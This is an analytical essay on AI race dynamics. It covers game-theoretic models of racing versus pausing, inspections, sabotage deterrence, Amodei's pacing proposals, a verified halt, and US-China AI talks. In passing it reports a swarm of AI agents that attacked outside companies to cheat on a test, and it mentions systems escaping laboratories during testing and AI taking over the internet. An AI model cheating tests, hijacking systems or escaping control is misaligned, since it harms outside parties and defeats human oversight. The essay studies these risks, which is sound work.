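Without estimating the risk of losing control, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that the case for racing requires: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what else follows from these assumptions.

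If the assumptions are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. This danger would not arise if China had not noticed what superintelligence can do, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but such large data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

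A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive lead before rivals could copy it or intervene, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country would not build superintelligence if it believed its rival would not build it.

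In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if neither builds and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the other side has more than about an 11% chance of cooperating. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would be 50%.

This is a good answer to people who think the military stakes make a race inevitable, but it does not prove that the race is a trust dilemma. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, a country must also prefer having no superintelligence to building one unopposed. The argument for that preference relies heavily on the assumption that governments care mainly about survival. If a country wants only to be safe and its rival has stopped, winning adds little. W is then close to zero, and so is the risk at which pausing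 becomes better.

A government that wants economic growth, medical cures or power over others has more to gain from an unopposed project. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", which suggests it wants more than to be left alone.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that cares about survival could accept a large risk of extinction. Suppose the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either Chinese domination or a loss of control. If the United States considers these outcomes as bad as its own system killing everyone, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if a treaty reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would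 do better to stop.

### Rivals who disagree about the risk

In these models, both sides estimate the same risk, but real governments may disagree widely. Suppose two governments both think extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good, so that the crossover is 1%. The first puts the risk at 5% and the second at 0.5%. The first would keep a treaty it trusted, but the second would gain by cheating. If the first government knows this, it expects its rival to race, and its best reply is to race too. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome for both, and further evidence of danger helps only if it persuades that government.

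Abraham and colleagues therefore say that cooperation depends on the rivals agreeing that the risks exceed the benefits of being first. There are some signs that they could come to agree. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though it is hard for outsiders to know how much weight he gives it.

Disagreement is more dangerous when developers think their own work is safer than their rivals', as many do. Tan shows that this belief can turn fear of extinction into a reason to race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, deploying first appears to reduce the expected loss from 15 to 10. Tan calls this difference of 5 the "saviour premium". With a deployment cost of 1, the country would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even if AGI were worth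 nothing in itself.

If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the premium would be 50, so a country that feared extinction more would race harder. The rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one, and they cannot both be right. Exchanging safety research could reduce the premium by making the two systems more equally safe, and mutual inspection could reduce it by showing that they are already equally safe.

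### The people who choose

Countries do not make decisions as single minds. Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the payoffs for people in the race can differ from the payoffs for society. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune care a lot.

Suppose the public thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as its country's victory would be good, while the head of a company thinks it would be only 4 times as bad as winning would be good, because winning would bring enormous wealth and perhaps a much longer life. The crossover formula then gives 1% for the public and 20% for the head of the company. At a risk of 10%, the public would want to keep a treaty that the head of the company would want to break.

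Companies also influence what governments believe about their rivals. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying that portrays China as racing comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so such claims can help start a race that neither government wanted. Elections add another difficulty, because a party that hopes to stay in office may care more about the next few years than the country's long-term interests.

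There may also be more than two players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes could not compete with the leaders today, but cheaper computing could change that. If a pause depended on ten other developers, each with an independent 90% chance of complying, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten complied. A government that needed 49% confidence would have it in each developer, but would still expect the pause to fail.

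### What inspectors can change

In a stag hunt, inspectors mainly have to reassure each side that the other is pausing, which they can do without catching every violation. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 70% likely to keep a treaty, but fears defeat so much that it will pause only if it is at least 84% confident. Inspectors, who would detect a secret project four times out of five, then search and find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the government should now be about 92% confident, which is enough for it to keep pausing.

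Katzke and Futerman add that imperfect inspections are enough if both sides consider a race much worse than a pause. They see a lack of political will as the greater obstacle.

Inspections can also make cheating less profitable. Suppose inspectors detect a secret project with probability d, early enough for the other side to catch up. A cheat who is caught ends up in an equal race instead of running unopposed, so in the post's model the treaty is stable if

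q × D > (1 − d) × (1 − q) × W

If extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes better than racing once the risk of extinction exceeds 10%. Inspectors who catch 80% of cheats lower that threshold to about 2.2%.

If cheating were always caught in time, the crossover would be zero, so any nonzero risk of extinction would be enough to keep both sides in the treaty, even though the loss is finite. Cheating could then lead only to a race between equals, in which the chances of winning and losing cancel out and the risk of extinction remains. But this holds only if the rivals are equally matched, the pause has no drawbacks or remaining risk, and each side can gain only at the other's expense. Cures for diseases would benefit both sides, so a race could be worth something to each of them on average, and a very small risk would no longer settle whether to race.

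Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating without learning how to attack the country they are inspecting. This is a serious problem for AI in general, since armies and hospitals may use the same models and chips. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would need the largest data centres, which a country could keep separate from its military computers.

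They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Inspectors would then miss more secret projects. If they caught only 20% of cheats instead of 80%, the crossover in the same example would rise from about 2.2% to 8.2%. At a 5% risk of extinction, the rivals would then face a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stable treaty.

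## Races that unfold over time and hidden progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why an outcome both men prefer is so hard to reach.

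A model in which each side chooses only once can't fully settle whether to race or coordinate, because real laboratories watch each other and can change speed from month to month. A laboratory that breaks an agreement may gain only a short lead before its rivals respond, and expecting that response may be enough to make it comply. Whether it complies depends heavily on how quickly its rivals would notice a violation.

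### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate, a yearly chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed g, as fast as safety does.

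A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by a percentage α, and a year of full-speed progress by its rival lowers them by a smaller percentage β. Suppose α is 10%, β is 6% and g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both pace, they grow by 2% a year without any risk. Racing therefore adds two percentage points of growth, and joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

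λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard rate, which may rise over time. In this example, the cutoff is 0.5 × 4%, or 2% a year.

If the effective hazard is below 2%, the firms race. An agreement to pace would fail even if each firm knew its rival would respond to cheating by racing forever, because both prefer a race to mutual pacing. Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

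The upper cutoff of 5% is (1 − g) × α. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full 10% return on its own progress. This reduces the risk only while the firm is ahead, because the hazard depends on the leader. Above 5%, a firm with a lead would rather wait at the threshold for a while than keep racing, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

In the single-choice model of the race, a firm that cheated raced alone and could win the whole prize. In this model, the rival sees the cheating at once and joins in, so cheating leads only to a joint race. That makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't lower the cutoff to zero, because a joint race still makes both firms richer until a disaster happens.

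Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the hazard rate above the threshold is constant, the cutoff falls from 2% to 1%, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which favours racing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that this effect never outweighs the first. If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero as firms move further above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

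Patience matters if the hazard rises over time. Suppose the hazard starts at zero when the race begins and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. Firms that discount future profits by 6% a year face an effective hazard of about 2.9%, so they can sustain pacing. Firms that discount them by 15% give much less weight to the dangerous later years, so their effective hazard is only about 1.5% and they race.

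### What the firms leave out

A firm in this model loses only its future profits in a disaster, so a small positive risk does not stop it from racing. If the risk of disaster stays at 1% a year, both firms race forever. The chance of disaster is then 39% within 50 years and 63% within a century, and disaster is certain eventually.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Suppose each firm discounts the future by 6% a year and counts a disaster as an extra fixed loss equal to 1,000 years of its current profits. The cutoff then falls from 2% to about 0.13% a year. A firm that earned $10 billion a year and valued each life on Earth at the American government's figure of $11.8 million would count a loss of more than nine million years of profits. Its cutoff would be about one in six million a year.

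Almost any risk that people seriously discuss would then be enough for pacing. But the cutoff stays above zero for any finite loss. The model also favors pacing by assuming that everyone knows where the safety threshold is and that staying below it is perfectly safe. If pacing carried its own risk, firms would have to compare two risks again.

Firms can race too fast even by their own standards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his illustrative baseline, racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three moved at the common speed that is best for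 them as a group, the takeoff would last 69 months with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. This comparison counts only the laboratories' own stakes, so they would gain from a binding rule even if they cared about nobody else.

One laboratory cannot get most of this benefit by slowing down alone. When it adopts the slower speed in Gan's baseline, its rivals slow down only part of the way. This limits the good a company can do by setting an example, but does not eliminate it.

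### Risk that continues during a pause

Whether a pause removes the danger depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes if technology crosses an unknown line, so a firm that has stopped without a disaster can keep using what it has built with no further risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from systems more capable than people know how to control, so firms that pause above the safety threshold remain in danger every year until safety research catches up.

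The second assumption seems more realistic for misaligned AI. A system that has behaved well for a year may meet a new situation, or someone may give it access to new tools. People can also keep running more copies of it even if nobody trains a better one.

If the hazard is a constant 3% a year and safety research needs five years to catch up, a pause carries a 14% chance of disaster before it makes anyone safe. With the same growth figures as before and a 6% discount rate, five years is also about the longest that profit-seeking firms would wait. If safety were further behind, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. An agreement that would work today may therefore no longer be possible after a few more years of racing.

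If existing systems have a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe when a two-year pause begins, the pause carries a risk of about 10% at the rate of safety progress Gan assumes, 64% a year, and 21% without any progress. If all the danger came from using existing systems rather than building new ones, slower development could mean only more months of exposure. Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, which makes reaching that point sooner look safer than it would if the most capable systems stayed dangerous.

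So a rule that requires a pause whenever racing carries any risk would not necessarily eliminate that risk. A government could lower it further by ordering companies to withdraw their most dangerous systems from use. Neither model includes this option, because capability in both can stop growing but cannot fall.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms usually have better models internally than the ones they sell. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's new model only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead during that lag, before its rival responds. If firms developing safely advance at half of full speed, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. If the rival then races too, the gap never closes, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

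The table shows the longest lag at which pacing survives, calculated from the model's formulas with g at 0.5, a 6% discount rate and a constant hazard. Under mild rivalry, α is 10% and β is 6%. Under fierce rivalry, α is 50% and β is 46%, so a lead takes much more from the rival. The cutoff is 2% in both cases.

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest lag under mild rivalry | Longest lag under fierce rivalry |
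|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pacing always fails | Pacing always fails |
| 2.1% | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years | 6 months |
| 3% | 9.1 years | 1 year |
| 6% | Any lag | 3.3 years |

Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing, or when a small lead is worth a lot. At a 3% hazard, fierce rivals who can hide their work for 18 months will race, but they could pace if inspectors shortened that to six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work within the companies and report on models before release. This reporting would not help in the first row, where the firms would race even if they could see everything.

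The model assumes that a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. This leaves out systems that escape from a laboratory during testing and systems that help build their successors before the public knows about them. Both omissions are reasons to think the model understates the value of inspecting internal work.

*Racing to Ruin* adds a problem of trust. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If that delay is too long, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If this suspicion is strong, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, but if it is very weak, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

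At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. A firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision has less reason to stop first, since it loses little by waiting for confirmation. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a firm that stops first then knows its rival will see this and follow almost immediately.

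### When information makes a race more dangerous

An older, much-cited model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to recommend secrecy. In it, several teams each draw a skill level at random, from 0 up to a maximum μ, and then choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 1 if they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster and 0 if they don't mind who wins.

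The table gives the chance of disaster in two races between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also make the team's own victory, which already has an even chance of happening, more dangerous. The gain and the loss cancel out. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak. If everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close contests. A leader whose skill is only 0.2 above its rival's chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

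In the second row, where skill matters less and the rivals dislike each other less, telling everyone about both teams is safer than letting each team know only about itself. So even in this model, more information isn't always worse, though complete ignorance is safest in both rows.

The conflict with the case for transparency arises mainly because the rivals in each model learn different things and can respond differently. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their competitors are and then make a single decision. They never see whether a competitor has cut corners, so they can't deter it by threatening to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals have done and can change course. Rivals can hold each other to an agreement if they can see what the others are doing, but learning how strong the others are can encourage a close rival to take one last gamble. Inspectors might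 therefore do best to report whether each laboratory is keeping to the agreed speed without publishing exactly how close the race is.

This is difficult in practice, because an inspector who confirms that two laboratories are at the same permitted level also reveals to each that the other is close behind. The agreement then has to be strong enough to hold when both laboratories know this.

Armstrong and his coauthors also assume that luck plays no part in who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the basic structure of Armstrong's model but let the weaker side win sometimes. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead, and a number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning,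 and a lead of 0.5 gives a 95% chance. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the same as Armstrong's, in which the leader always wins.

Luck makes cutting corners less useful, because a small lead no longer guarantees a win. In one example with strong enmity, revealing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own if m is above 6, and safer if m is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is probably low when nobody knows how to build a technology and high when the technology improves on an existing one. Openness about capabilities therefore looks safer if superintelligence needs an unexpected discovery, while Armstrong's warning applies more strongly if it needs only more computing power and familiar methods.

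Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the Cold War to illustrate how openness can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Openness would probably have calmed that race. But in 1957, the launch of Sputnik publicly showed Americans that they were behind in a close contest, and they hurried to catch up. These cases fit the theory, but four or five examples chosen by the researchers who proposed it are a weak test. In their own summary of the work, they warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

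They also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, which tempts it to cut corners. The weaker side also has a reason to be more careful, because its choices now affect the risk even if it loses. The temptation has the larger effect, so the overall risk rises. This would apply to AI if a second laboratory could still release a dangerous system after the first had succeeded, but not if the first superintelligence stopped all the others.

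Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing capabilities. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger created by its own research, so they would all slow to the speed that was best for them collectively. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and what they published would also reach foreign rivals, so openness in practice might spread dangerous capabilities without ending the race.

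### How soon the rivals expect AGI

A threat to race later can deter a country from racing now only if enough time remains before AGI arrives. In the repeated version of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between normal and accelerated programmes in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country keeps to the normal programme until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

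Suppose, as in the earlier example, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that each country earns 1 per round if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. The table shows how large the shared cost of accelerated AGI must be for both countries to keep holding back.

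| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Restraint lasts if the shared cost is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0 |

If AGI is certain to arrive this round, neither country can threaten to retaliate later, so the answer is the same as when they choose only once. If the chance is 20%, the countries have so many profitable rounds ahead of them that any shared loss is enough to sustain restraint, which would last even if accelerating carried no extra danger. This assumes that two restrained countries earn more from ordinary AI than two accelerating ones, perhaps because they waste less on duplicated effort. If accelerating earned both countries more, a long wait would make restraint harder to sustain.

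A change in beliefs about timing can therefore start a race even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that expected dates for AGI have consistently moved earlier, with central estimates from several methods in the 2030s, but it describes those methods as immature. In the example, a shared cost of 0.6 is enough to keep both governments from accelerating when they think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in each round. If a new forecast raises their estimate to 50%, the same cost is no longer enough, and both accelerate.

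## Courses of action between racing and a ban

Governments and AI companies have options besides racing at full speed and stopping forever. They can build a lead and use the extra time for safety work, threaten to sabotage a rival's project, agree on a slower pace, or halt together until development is safer. All of these options leave some risk of extinction, and a rival can weaken each of them.

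### Spending a lead on safety

A country that races at full speed to the end gives safety research no extra time. Aschenbrenner's plan to pause at the most dangerous moment would give it at most six to nine extra months, if Chhabra is right about the size of the American lead.

The leader also has to recognize the dangerous point in development before passing it. A rival can shorten the pause by stealing the leader's models. A competitor in the same country may be only weeks behind, so one company can't use a national lead to pause unless its American competitors slow down too.

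### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that countries could hold one another back without trusting each other. If one of them seemed close to dominating the rest with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with attacks on its data centres. A country that expected this would have little reason to rush. The three writers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

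This plan doesn't require governments to agree about misalignment, because a government that fears only its rival's victory still has enough reason to sabotage the rival's project. If an undisturbed project carries a 10% risk of extinction and sabotage stops four out of five such projects, the risk falls to 2%. But an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and if it only delayed the project, the attacker would have to risk war again to stop it.

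A rival could hide its work or spread it over many sites, and AI may improve gradually, with no obvious point at which to strike. Threats of sabotage therefore look more useful for enforcing an agreed limit than as a substitute for one.

### Amodei's two essays

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes slowing down by agreement, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies to cheat on a test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time would be useful now because today's models are worth studying.

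His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that good choices can make it very small, though never zero. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe it could not develop AI safely, he writes, it would stop.

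Amodei is surely right that the risk is not fixed, but one company controls only part of it. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, and each system has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 41%. If one company cuts its risk to 1%, the total is still 35%, but if all five do, it is 5%. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will spread good practice through what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its competitors race too. He adds that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

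The fear of authoritarian states is a strong reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a verified pause that also binds those states. Amodei's remaining arguments against a joint pause are that it would be difficult in practice, that delay has drawbacks, and that he is confident AI can be developed safely.

### How much time the waiting periods would gain

Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limit is the most specific of these. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

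The AI Futures Project has modelled both. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. Companies could keep doing research with their older models during each wait, so the total delay would be shorter than the sum of the waits.

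The table shows what such delays might achieve if building superintelligence without delay carried a 20% risk of extinction and nothing went wrong during the wait.

| Time gained for safety research | Remaining risk if research halves it every year | Remaining risk if research removes a tenth every year |
|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed racing) | 20% | 20% |
| 4 weeks (14-day waits) | 19.0% | 19.8% |
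| 5 months (60- to 90-day waits) | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| 9 months (spending the whole American lead) | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 years | 5.0% | 16.2% |
| 10 years (a long halt) | 0.02% | 7.0% |

Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk fits the middle column. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is closer to the last column. Reducing the risk by even one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so a short delay would be well worth it if every leading company waited. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor can keep going and cancel much of the delay.

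In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models lead to a system nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he needs to stop.

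Slowing down helps if the fog might lift before the car reaches the edge, and Amodei expects safety research to lift it in time. But slowing by 5 km/h gains very little time. The comparison also leaves out the other cars. If any of them can take everybody over the edge, a driver who stops removes only one source of danger. Häggström answers that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he wants laboratories to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He says this because he thinks the danger is large, not merely above zero.

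The AI Futures Project also wants the United States to move first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

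An American pause might be too short to negotiate a full treaty. It might last only about six months, whereas the first strategic arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years. The first deal would therefore probably have to be a short joint pause, with a fuller treaty to follow.

### Who gains from pacing

Some critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his September proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can be independent without government power behind them. He argues that evaluators who earn much less than the company staff they work beside will soon apply for jobs there, while those paid well by the company's investors will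 share the staff's interests. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

The agreement that American companies signed two weeks later supports part of this criticism. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "existential risks to humanity".

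In his November essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf by calling for mandatory rules and a government power to block dangerous models. A waiting period would also slow the leader most, since it would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Audits, however, would favor large companies, which can afford them more easily than small ones. Rules that suit Anthropic may still reduce the risk, but legislators have good reason not to let the company write them.

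### A verified halt

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement to show how such a prohibition could work. Lifland names this agreement as one of two deals the United States might seek.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many arithmetic operations can be used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside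 monitored facilities.

The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they make an exception because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

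A rival could refuse to join the halt or run a secret project. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the rival's project, so a halt may depend on the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they think it more dangerous to let perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence.

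The design may already need revision. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. Amodei says AI has begun to do this research.

### Whether a halt could ever end

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and building it has "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest further conditions, including an alignment field with years of proven success, strong controls against misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They expect this could take decades.

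None of these conditions requires the risk to be zero. Scientists agree that flying is safe although aircraft sometimes crash. A rule against building superintelligence while any risk remains would ban it permanently, because no test or proof can rule out every error, including an error in the proof itself. Supporters of a temporary halt therefore need to accept some level of risk.

A rule that always favours the option with the lower risk of extinction could permit development, but only because a halt is dangerous too. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that each year of a halt carries a 0.2% chance that a secret project or another disaster kills everyone, and that a successful launch ends this yearly danger. To minimize the total chance of extinction, the coalition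 should wait about 22 years, until the risk of launching has fallen to about 1.9%. After that, each year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. If the halt were safe, the coalition would wait for ever, because every year of research would lower the total risk.

Scher and colleagues write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

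### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI without agreeing to slow down. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that both leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

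Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their September summit in Washington (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account of the talks, as described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, mentions jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and likened the fears of extinction to a hoax. His reason for not cooperating more closely was that "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

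According to The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing also rejected the American warnings of September as "fearmongering", and the more immediate concern in China is that people will use AI to tear society apart. In November, however, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The researcher Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

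Four days after the article appeared, and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

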